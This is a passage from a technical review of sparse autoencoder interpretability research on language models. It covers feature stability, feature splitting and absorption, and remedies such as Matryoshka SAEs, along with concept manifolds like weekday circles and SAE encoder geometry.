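The layer has enough dimensions for k = 64, slightly too few for k = 128 and far too few for k = 256. The close agreement fits the idea that a dictionary stops being unique when it allows too many active features, but it may be a coincidence because the formula omits an unknown constant. There were other problems at k = 256. Only about a fifth of the features were active often enough for Lim and colleagues to analyse, and only about 16 percent of those were stable.

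Frequency was a poor predictor of stability in these SAEs, although the recovery principle implies that common features should be the stable ones. With k at 64, in random pairs of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was active more often in only 61 percent of pairs. Crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, was a better predictor. The stable feature was more crowded in about 82 percent of pairs.

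Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since an isolated direction seems easier to find again than one among many similar ones. They think crowded regions may represent important concepts, and that features for these concepts appear in every training run. The matches don't seem to occur just because crowded regions contain so many directions, since matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature and its second-best match had almost no correlation.

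The theory of atoms offers a less welcome explanation for crowding. Peng and colleagues argue that SAE features often have similar directions because they are mixtures that share an atom. For example, several features for places in San Francisco might each contain an atom for the region. If that is also true in Pythia, the features most likely to reappear with a new seed may be mixtures. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

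### New combinations of factors

Someone who knows what purple and octagons look like can recognise a purple octagon without having seen one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether SAEs can do something similar, using artificial activations with known factors. In the simplest case, the training data contained factors 1 and 2 together and factors 2 and 3 together, but never factors 1 and 3 together. They then tested the SAE on inputs that contained 1 and 3.

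The SAEs did poorly on the new combinations. For comparison, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, which searches for a sparse description of each input separately instead of using a trained encoder. When they gave FISTA the correct dictionary, a classifier using its descriptions could tell with about 97 percent accuracy whether one chosen factor was strongly present, even with 10,000 factors. The activations therefore contained enough information to handle new combinations.

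The main problem seems to be the SAE's dictionary, rather than the shortcuts its encoder learned from the combinations it was trained on. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with FISTA and kept the dictionary, the results hardly improved. Many of the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong, and a better search can't correct them.

A classical method that alternates between searching for sparse descriptions and updating the dictionary worked better with up to 500 factors. Its classifier reached 92 percent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe on the raw activations. But with 5,000 factors, it also learned poor directions. More training data improved this method in a smaller experiment but didn't close the gap for the SAEs.

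No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on a language model. Instead, they compared the methods on eight ordinary classification tasks with activations from Gemma 2 2B. The classical method averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, the raw activations 95.6 percent and a top-k SAE 94.6 percent. These differences are small, and the tasks didn't involve new combinations of concepts.

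The training data in the simplest case also don't meet the recovery principle's conditions, because factor 1 never appears without factor 2. Language allows so many combinations of factors that any training set will omit most of them. Whether the combinations it includes are enough to separate two factors probably varies from pair to pair.

### There may be no atoms to find

Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem shows that if a sparse description meets the theorem's conditions, no other description is as efficient. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that atoms exist, and they add that a conclusion as strong as uniqueness could even count as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

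One reason for doubt is that a network's behavior can reflect a rule or fact that no direction represents. A chess program might always move its knights correctly because of many small calculations, with no part that represents the rule for knights. Conversely, a network might have a direction for a temporary quantity, such as how many times it has repeated a step, and that direction could be an atom even though it matches no property of the text.

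The parts a network uses also needn't add up to its activations. Suppose one later layer uses "red" to identify a colour, another uses "triangle" to identify a shape, and a third uses "red triangle" to recognise a warning sign. All three might be readable from the same activation. But if the activation is the sum of the directions for "red" and "triangle", adding a contribution for "red triangle" would count the same information twice. A dictionary can rebuild the activation from the two parts or from the combination, but either choice leaves out something the network uses.

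The days of the week form a circle, which also conflicts with the simplest view, that each concept has one direction. Peng and colleagues reply that several ordinary features can produce a curved shape when they are active together.

### Neurons as an alternative

Another challenge comes from researchers who think a network's neurons are already suitable units. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would change what the network computes. Neurons therefore give a preferred set of axes without a sparsity rule or a second network to train.

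Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He cautions that these numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

He thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and extended it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In vision models, he found that smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Narrow and wide SAEs differ in a similar way, but here the difference is between the networks' own neurons.

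*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, gives more systematic evidence and concludes that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one test, summarized by inneratom-ai, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer, and the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9 percent. However, larger models need more neurons per token.

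How many concepts a neuron has also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model produce "John" when the subject is either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have nothing in common as inputs, but the neuron contributes the same word for both. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods can.

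If neurons are as good as this suggests, they may themselves be the best dictionary, with no need to learn a separate one. But a neuron with a clear function can still combine factors, and in the networks used for colour and motion judgements, single neurons didn't separate the two.

### A unique dictionary of combinations

Even if sparsity singled out one dictionary, its features might not be ones that people separate. In the earlier example of a layer with four neurons, each neuron responds to only one combination of colour and shape. Their four directions satisfy every condition of the uniqueness theorem, with M = 4 and K = 1. The only correct dictionary for this layer therefore has a feature for each combination and none for colour or shape alone. An SAE that learned this dictionary would describe the network correctly, but most people could easily sort the same pictures by colour alone.

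Conversely, if a network stored brightness and saturation along separate directions and both varied freely, they could be atoms even though they are integral for most people.

Stability also doesn't establish that a feature is an atom. In the Gemini SAE with 512 features, 470 had a match after retraining with another seed, but only 303 had a match in every wider SAE. So at least 167 features, about a third of the dictionary, were reproducible at that width but not matched in every wider SAE. By the theory's own standards, many of these are probably mixtures that a narrow dictionary learns repeatedly.

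Peng and colleagues suspect that people and AI models favour similar concepts because both use sparse representations. As evidence for universal concepts, they cite the Swadesh list, a set of meanings such as "red", "round", "river" and "year" for which nearly all languages have words. But a common word needn't stand for a single dimension. "Foal" means a young horse, but people can easily think about an animal's age and species separately. "Red" covers a range of hues, brightnesses and saturations, so a feature could match the word perfectly and still combine all three.

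## Feature splitting and feature absorption

When one factor always implies another, the preference for few active features causes different problems from the merging of "red" with "triangle". Every foal is a horse, for example, and every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S, whereas a triangle can be any colour.

Suppose a narrow SAE has a feature that is active on every word starting with S. A wider SAE for the same model might contain any of the following instead.

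| | Features in the wider SAE | Active on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | "Starts with S" and "short" | Both |
| Splitting | "Starts with capital S" and "starts with small s" | "Starts with small s" |
| Absorption | "Starts with S, except 'short'" and "short" | "Short" only |
| Combined feature | "Adjective starting with S" | "Adjective starting with S" |

Splitting replaces the general feature with narrower ones that together cover the same cases. Absorption leaves a feature that still looks general but has exceptions, which is worse for anyone using it as a detector. A combined feature joins two factors, neither of which implies the other, such as being an adjective and starting with S.

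Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found the "short" exception in a real SAE and named the effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The SAE has about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, and comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Its feature 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", is active instead.

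The direction of feature 1085, the "short" feature, has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the letter direction. When Chanin and colleagues turned it off, the model's preference for the answer "S" fell far more than when they turned off any other feature. After they removed the letter direction from feature 1085, turning it off had no significant effect. The feature was therefore supplying the information that "short" starts with S.

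### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation is s for "small" and s + t for "short". Chanin and colleagues describe the amount of absorption with a number δ between 0 and 1.

| Feature | Encoder row | Direction (decoder) | Activation on "small" | Activation on "short" |
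|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | s − δt | s | 1 | 1 − δ |
| "Short" | t | t + δs | 0 | 1 |

For "short", the decoder computes

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

which is exactly right for every δ. The activations add up to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases. At δ = 1, the "short" feature contains the whole letter direction, and the number of active features has dropped from 2 to 1.

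If we fix the length of the "short" feature's direction at 1, the activations add up to 1.41 at δ = 1, so the total falls by as much as it does with a "red triangle" feature. But absorption doesn't require an extra feature in the dictionary. The "short" feature can absorb the letter direction without adding it to the wrong reconstructions, because "short" always starts with S. If the "triangle" feature absorbed the direction for "red", the SAE would add red to its reconstructions of blue triangles, and it would need a third feature, for red triangles only, to avoid this.

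Chanin and colleagues confirmed the argument with artificial activations built from four factors. When the factors occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. When a specific factor occurred only alongside a general one, the general factor's feature switched off whenever the specific factor was present. The features for the two unrelated factors were still correct. An SAE with a batch top-k rule, which limits the average number of active features across a batch of inputs, showed the same pattern in a slightly larger test.

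Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general factor vary a little, its feature usually still activated, but weakly. The general feature's activation was 0.22 when both factors had strength 1, and fell to zero when the general factor's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, the specific factor occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, and the general feature's activation was 0.67 when both were present.

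Confusingly, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the opposite result, where a general feature replaces the specific ones. In their model, an input contains k members of a family at once, such as an apple, a banana and a pear. Each is the sum of a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 and a direction of its own with length α. If every active feature costs λ, one feature per fruit costs λk and leaves no error, while a single "fruit" feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single feature is cheaper if

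λ > α²k/(k − 1)

When α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.375 for three. With only one fruit, using the general feature never gives a lower loss. The word "short" is like the one-fruit case because a token is only one word, so this theory doesn't explain the exception in feature 6510.

### The first-letter task

For most concepts, it is hard to tell whether a feature has missed a case, because people can disagree about, for example, whether a passage is about mathematics. Chanin and colleagues tested features for a token's first letter, which depends only on spelling, so they could label every token with certainty.

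"A is for Absorption" gave Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". The model usually got this right. The paper also trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word itself, to measure how much information about the letter was available at each layer. For each letter, it then chose the SAE feature whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction.

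They compared the features with the probes by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. Feature 6510 scored 0.81. No SAE matched the probes on average. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter features missed many words but were usually right when active. In SAEs with a high L0, they caught more words but also responded to many that started with other letters. The best average scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The best L0 also varied by letter, so these ranges are not a general recommendation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later tests favoured a higher L0.

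To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to k features. They trained a probe on all the features with a penalty that favours small weights, kept the k features with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on those alone. If allowing one more feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. In one SAE, F1 for L rose by about 0.08 when the probe could use a second feature, and by less than 0.01 with each further feature. One of the two features responded to capital L and the other to lowercase l. For N, no additional feature raised F1 by as much as 0.01.

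Measuring absorption takes a few more steps:

1. Find all of a letter's features with the k-sparse probe, so that ordinary splitting doesn't count as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features is active.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much turning off each active feature would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters.
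4. Count the token as absorbed if one feature has an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other, and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is then

absorbed tokens / tokens the linear probe classifies correctly

For example, suppose the probe is right about 1,000 tokens that start with S. If the letter features miss 200 of them, and 120 of those 200 pass the last step, the absorption rate is 12 percent.

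This measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores tokens on which the letter feature is weakly active and tokens where several features share the letter direction. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a variant that includes partial absorption and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

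Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in SAEs with about 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, and it rose as L0 fell. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Splitting also became more common at lower L0. Bussmann and colleagues later used the first-letter task on a batch top-k SAE for Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40. They measured an absorption rate of 0.49, meaning that about half of the tokens the probe classified correctly were absorbed.

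Some missed cases are not due to absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trends with width and sparsity, but also describes SAEs with an L0 below about 50 whose letter features were active on only 9 to 70 percent of the letter's tokens. These SAEs had no feature for the whole letter, and no other features had absorbed the missing tokens.

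### Whether general features return

Peng and colleagues predict that general features lost to absorption at one width will return in wider dictionaries. If they are right, absorption does not always increase with width, and training larger dictionaries need not make general features less and less reliable. They extend their recovery principle to families with one general factor and two specific ones. If such a family is common enough, a wide dictionary with the right number of active features should have one feature that is active in the same cases as the general factor, and one for each specific factor.

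This result differs from the proof that absorption lowers the loss because the two make different assumptions about strength. Chanin and colleagues give both factors a strength of 1. Suppose instead that "starts with S" has strength 0.5 and "short" has strength 1. With full absorption, the "short" feature adds a full unit of the letter direction, so the "starts with S" feature would need an activation of −0.5 to correct it. ReLU doesn't allow negative activations, so the reconstruction is wrong. Peng and colleagues assume that strengths vary enough for such cases to occur. The dispute therefore depends partly on how strongly a language model represents the first letter of "short" compared with the rest of the word.

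Peng and colleagues attribute feature splitting to the number of features an SAE has available for a family of related concepts. If the family is "pet", "dog" and "cat", an SAE with one feature available does best with "pet" plus a little of each animal. With two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single feature is active on all pets. With three, it can represent all three concepts separately, but only if two features can be active at once.

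They tested the prediction on the same Gemini and Nemotron embedding models as before, with three hierarchies:

- 200,000 English words, grouped by first letter and by first two letters
- 69,182 cities, grouped by country and continent
- 123,495 species, grouped at six levels from kingdom to genus

For each category, they chose the feature and activation threshold that classified half of the data best, then measured F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest with either 65,536 or 131,072 features.

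The feature for words starting with "a" was the clearest example of a general feature that disappeared and returned. The table shows the share of each group that the Gemini SAE's best "starts with a" feature detected.

| Width | Active features | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

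At width 2,048, other features covered most of the missing words. One detected 87 percent of words starting with "ab", and its direction included part of the general "a" direction. This fits the definition of absorption better than splitting, the term Peng and colleagues use, because a general feature remained with large exceptions.

The widest SAE also had four times as many active features as the SAE of width 2,048. When Peng and colleagues retrained some of the narrower SAEs with 128 active features, the dip disappeared. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. This agrees with the finding that absorption increases as L0 falls, but it weakens the evidence that width alone restores general features.

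Allowing more active features may not work as well in a language model. In Gemma Scope, letter features in SAEs with a high L0 responded to too many words that started with other letters. Peng and colleagues also gave their embedding models one word at a time, while a language model's layers also have to represent the surrounding text.

Peng and colleagues also searched the widest Gemini SAE for hierarchies, looking for features that are usually active whenever some narrower feature is. They found 114,762 pairs, some of which form a chain from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns". Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tree SAE* that such overlap can be misleading. They found a feature for words such as "today" and "morning" that was also weakly active whenever an unrelated feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Peng and colleagues ignored very weak activations and required the overlap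 to be much greater than chance, which should remove many false pairs.

### Nested dictionaries and other remedies

The nested dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues introduced, called Matryoshka SAEs after the Russian dolls, are the best-known remedy. Their largest has 65,536 features, and its loss adds up five reconstruction errors:

‖x − x̂(2,048)‖² + ‖x − x̂(6,144)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(65,536)‖²

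where x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later. Without absorption, the first group rebuilds the activation s + t as s, with an error of 1. With full absorption, no feature in the first group is active, and the error is 2. The complete dictionary rebuilds the word perfectly either way, so absorption now raises the total loss. This protects a general feature only from specific features in later groups. If both were in the same group, absorption would lower the loss as before.

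On the first-letter task, with an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found large gains at a modest cost.

| | Ordinary batch top-k | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

Matryoshka SAEs also did better on tests of removing a single concept, such as removing gender from a classifier meant to identify professions. But they are prone to hedging, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that they don't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. They are widely used nonetheless. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3, which cover models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, use a Matryoshka loss.

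Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For each feature, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations across the batch. Suppose a batch contains 100 words starting with S, and four of them are "short".

| | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L1 total | 100 + 4 = 104 | 96 + 4√2 ≈ 101.7 |
| Batch total | √100 + √4 = 12 | √96 + √8 ≈ 12.6 |

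Absorption lowers the ordinary total but raises the batch total. Jin and colleagues apply the new penalty only to features with similar directions, so that it doesn't merge unrelated ones. Their proof depends on a condition that held for 88 percent of the absorbed pairs they checked. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the penalty reduced both splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both further but reconstructed the activations less well.

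Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE builds a hierarchy into the SAE by assigning specific features to general ones. A specific feature can activate only if its general feature is active too. For example, if the SAE assigned "short" to "starts with S", the "short" feature could never be active without the "starts with S" feature. In GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and reconstructed activations better. But they had many features that were never active, and some of the assigned pairs were unrelated in meaning.

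### Nested categories and human distinctions

"Starts with S" and "short" do not qualify as separable dimensions, because psychologists cannot use Garner's sorting task to decide whether they are separable or integral. The task's orthogonal condition requires every combination of the two factors, and the word "short" always starts with S.

Part of the comparison with people is still possible, because perceptual separability can hold in only one direction. We can test whether the "starts with S" feature responds to "short" the same way it responds to "small", even though we can't vary the first letter of "short". A feature with absorption fails this test. Most people who can spell would easily say that both words start with S, so absorption is a mismatch with human judgement, but it concerns categories and their members rather than separable dimensions.

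Using first letter and word ending as the factors instead would allow a full test, because "sun", "fun", "sit" and "fit" cover every combination of two first letters and two endings. Researchers could test whether people can sort the words by first letter while ignoring the ending, and whether an SAE has separate features for first letter and ending. If the SAE had only one feature for each word, it would have merged the two factors, just as a "red triangle" feature merges color and shape.

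Some splits follow human distinctions more closely than others. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a feature for punctuation marks splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. People have names for these marks and use them for different purposes, so each narrower feature matches a familiar category. But the SAE no longer has a single feature for punctuation, a category that people also recognise and the language model might use.

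The split between capital L and small l is different, because letter and case can vary independently. A person can name a letter regardless of its case, or say whether it is a capital without naming it. "Capital L" is therefore both a combined feature and a product of splitting. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this split a serious problem for interpretation, because both features are easy to identify and either level of detail might be useful.

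The exceptions that absorption creates are much harder to match with distinctions people make. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own feature. A person could easily sort names from other words, or female words from male ones, but would have no reason to form a category of female words that leaves out those two names.

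## Concepts that need more than one direction

The examples so far have given each factor a single direction, along which it can only be stronger or weaker. That doesn't suit the days of the week, since Sunday should be close to both Saturday and Monday. A model can place the days around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Researchers call such a shape, whose points are the values of one concept, a concept manifold. It can also be another curve or a surface.

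Concept manifolds are the closest thing in a network to integral dimensions, which people have trouble separating. If a model stored brightness and saturation together on one surface, an SAE would have to cover the surface with small patches or learn axes that people might not be able to interpret. The comparison with psychology predicts the same for other integral dimensions, and predicts that dimensions people separate easily, such as colour and shape, will each get a separate direction.

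### Directions and rays

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that the linear representation hypothesis had combined two claims. The first is that every factor has a single direction. The second is that factors are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the vector for two factors together is the sum of their separate vectors, and a factor becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. Olah thought the second claim mattered much more, and it allows a factor to have several dimensions.

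On this view, each day on the weekday circle lies on its own ray from the origin. The ray's angle gives the day, and the distance along it gives the intensity. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so a linear probe for "Tuesday" can work even though the days form a circle. But a continuous circle has infinitely many rays, and none of them is special.

The days could also be seven ordinary directions that happen to lie in one plane. Olah suggested looking at what lies between them. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, a continuous shape is the more natural description. He left open whether such a shape might still have privileged axes. Grau and Kemler Nelson asked much the same question about pitch and loudness.

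### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for concept manifolds. They reasoned that an SAE would cover a circle with many features whose directions are similar, because with only a few, too many would be active at once. They therefore grouped features by the cosine similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

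In GPT-2, one group of features arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, another did the same for the months, and a third for the years of the twentieth century. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a score that combined the separability and mixture indices. For the days, no rotation brought the mutual information between the two coordinates below 0.95 bits, so the circle doesn't split into two independent parts. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Most groups showed no such clear shape, and Engels and colleagues couldn't tell whether such shapes are rare or their method had missed others.

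Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, even though it has the circles too. They then moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points throughout the circle's plane in Mistral 7B, the answer depended on the point's angle.

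The plane they had found with SAE features worked nearly as well as one they fitted directly to the prompts. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.01 with the SAE plane and 2.58 with the fitted plane. When they used the same planes two layers earlier, the SAE plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. Mistral 7B also passed a version of Olah's test. "Very early on Tuesday" fell towards Monday on the circle, and "very late on Tuesday" towards Wednesday.

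These experiments suggested that the models add days by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead computes an ordinary sum first. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, the model produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time. When they copied from the addition prompt 6 + 8 into a month prompt, the model answered February.

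The model does the addition around layer 18, but the circle of months doesn't appear reliably at the position where the model gives its answer until layers 22 to 25. The circles it uses for the addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. Engels and colleagues changed the input day before any addition took place, so their result still shows that models read the day from its position on the circle, but it is poor evidence that they calculate by moving around the circle.

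### How an SAE covers a curve

Suppose the values of a concept lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular axes describe the plane, but an SAE needs four features for them, because activations can't be negative. It could also spread more features around the circle and rebuild each point from the two nearest. With n features, the smallest total activation that rebuilds the points exactly is, on average,

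tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Features around the circle | Average total activation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

Adding features therefore lowers the L1 penalty, as it does with "red triangle", although each extra feature lowers it by less than the last. If the circle contains only seven points, as with the days of the week, an SAE with one feature per day also needs only one active feature instead of two.

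Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a shape. Applied to temperature, they would look like this:

| | Features for temperature |
|---|---|
| Shattering | Each covers its own narrow range, with almost no overlap |
| Compact capture | The same few are active at every temperature, in different proportions |
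| Dilution | Many overlap, and no small group is enough to rebuild the whole curve |

Compact capture is the tidiest case because a small set of features serves as axes for the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial activations that mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features per input, shattering them with fewer and diluting them with more.

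They then trained five kinds of SAE on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, including top-k and Matryoshka SAEs, with 64 to 256 active features. For each concept, they added features one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the concept's shape the features could rebuild. Averaged across concepts and kinds of SAE, reconstruction kept improving well after there were more features than dimensions in the shape, so the SAEs had diluted the shapes. Low reconstruction error doesn't rule out dilution, since a large collection of overlapping patches can rebuild a curve accurately.

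*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of these researchers work, gives temperature as an example. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other. The labels may be accurate, but they don't show that the model has a continuous scale of temperature.

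Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of tiling in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. In a dictionary of 10 million features, they found ten that together cover the possible counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two features are active.

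The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95 percent of their variation. The ten features rebuild this curve well, with slight kinks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count, the model broke lines in different places. Unlike the months in Llama, this curve is also used in the model's calculation. Some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, detect when the line is almost full by rotating this curve against a similar one for the line width.

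A linear probe can predict the count from the activations very accurately (R² = 0.985), but if the counts lay on a straight line, 40 and 41 characters would have nearly the same direction, and so would 40 and 140. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippling curve is an efficient compromise between these two options. They accept the ten features as a valid description of the curve, but say that splitting a curve into many features imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand the calculation.

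Some features combine more like coordinates. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found a group of features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One is active in every such phrase, while others respond to "some of" or "all of". The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature for "many of", and weaker for "almost all of". The SAE's categories were more distinct when fewer features were active. Groups of features that are active together were also smaller and less common in wider SAEs, so combining in this way may be typical of narrow ones.

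### What tiling costs

Features that an SAE uses for one curve are not available for anything else. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled how an SAE would divide its features between common manifolds and rare concepts. Without manifolds, 100 million features would represent the 100 million most common concepts. In a simulation where the most common concept was a manifold that more features would always represent better, an SAE of that size represented only 3 million concepts.

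Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shapes of their manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres with points at varying distances from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more features after about two per dimension, one for each end of an axis. This is probably because a simple encoder has a fixed threshold, so a feature that covers a narrow arc at one intensity (distance from the centre) covers a wide arc at a higher intensity and may not activate at a lower one. The weekday circles in GPT-2 vary in intensity, and few features in the Gemma Scope SAEs had a near-duplicate. Michaud and colleagues left the question open, but the extreme case looks unlikely for these SAEs, and the dilution in Llama is a milder problem.

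Tiling could also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. A circle can be cut into patches in many equally good ways, so two SAEs could learn different features for it. Bhalla and colleagues add that steering one patch can push the activation off the curve instead of along it. When they moved activations smoothly from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly too.

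If a shape's features are scattered through a dictionary, researchers need a way to find them. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping features for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, didn't separate the three concepts. Methods based on which features are active together and which exclude each other worked better. The test was small, with three features per concept, but it may help explain why the earlier search found so few shapes. The best method also found a shape nobody had looked for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

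### Each SAE design assumes a geometry

A feature can represent a concept exactly only if it activates on all the inputs that contain the concept and no others. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that the encoder's design limits which sets of inputs can activate a feature.

With ReLU, a feature is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Suppose cold, mild and hot lie along a straight line. A single boundary can separate cold or hot from the other two, but it can't isolate mild. If the three lie on an arc, a single boundary can isolate mild too. Curvature therefore makes it easier for an SAE to have features for intermediate values, such as a count of 50 characters.

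Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in two dimensions. ReLU SAEs had features with a perfect F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but their best features scored no more than 0.5 for one that no flat boundary could separate. JumpReLU, a variant that sets activations below a threshold to zero, had the same problem.

Top-k SAEs have more flexible boundaries, but they are built on the assumption that every concept needs the same number of features. In a second experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a top-k SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in that cluster. A fixed k therefore can't suit both a concept that needs two features and one that needs thirty.

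Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each feature responds to an activation's distance from a particular point. Its features can cover bounded patches of any region, and the best scored 1 on both clusters in the first experiment. But this design makes tiling easier, and they warn that it can produce features that are too specialized. Their tests also used concepts that exclude one another, such as parts of speech, whereas colour and shape occur together in every picture. They conclude that no single design is best for all concepts, so the features in a dictionary partly reflect the choice of SAE.

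### Learning blocks instead of directions

If a concept occupies several dimensions, an SAE could have units with several dimensions too. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such an SAE a block-sparse featurizer. It groups its directions into blocks and limits how many blocks are active, but lets the directions within an active block vary freely.

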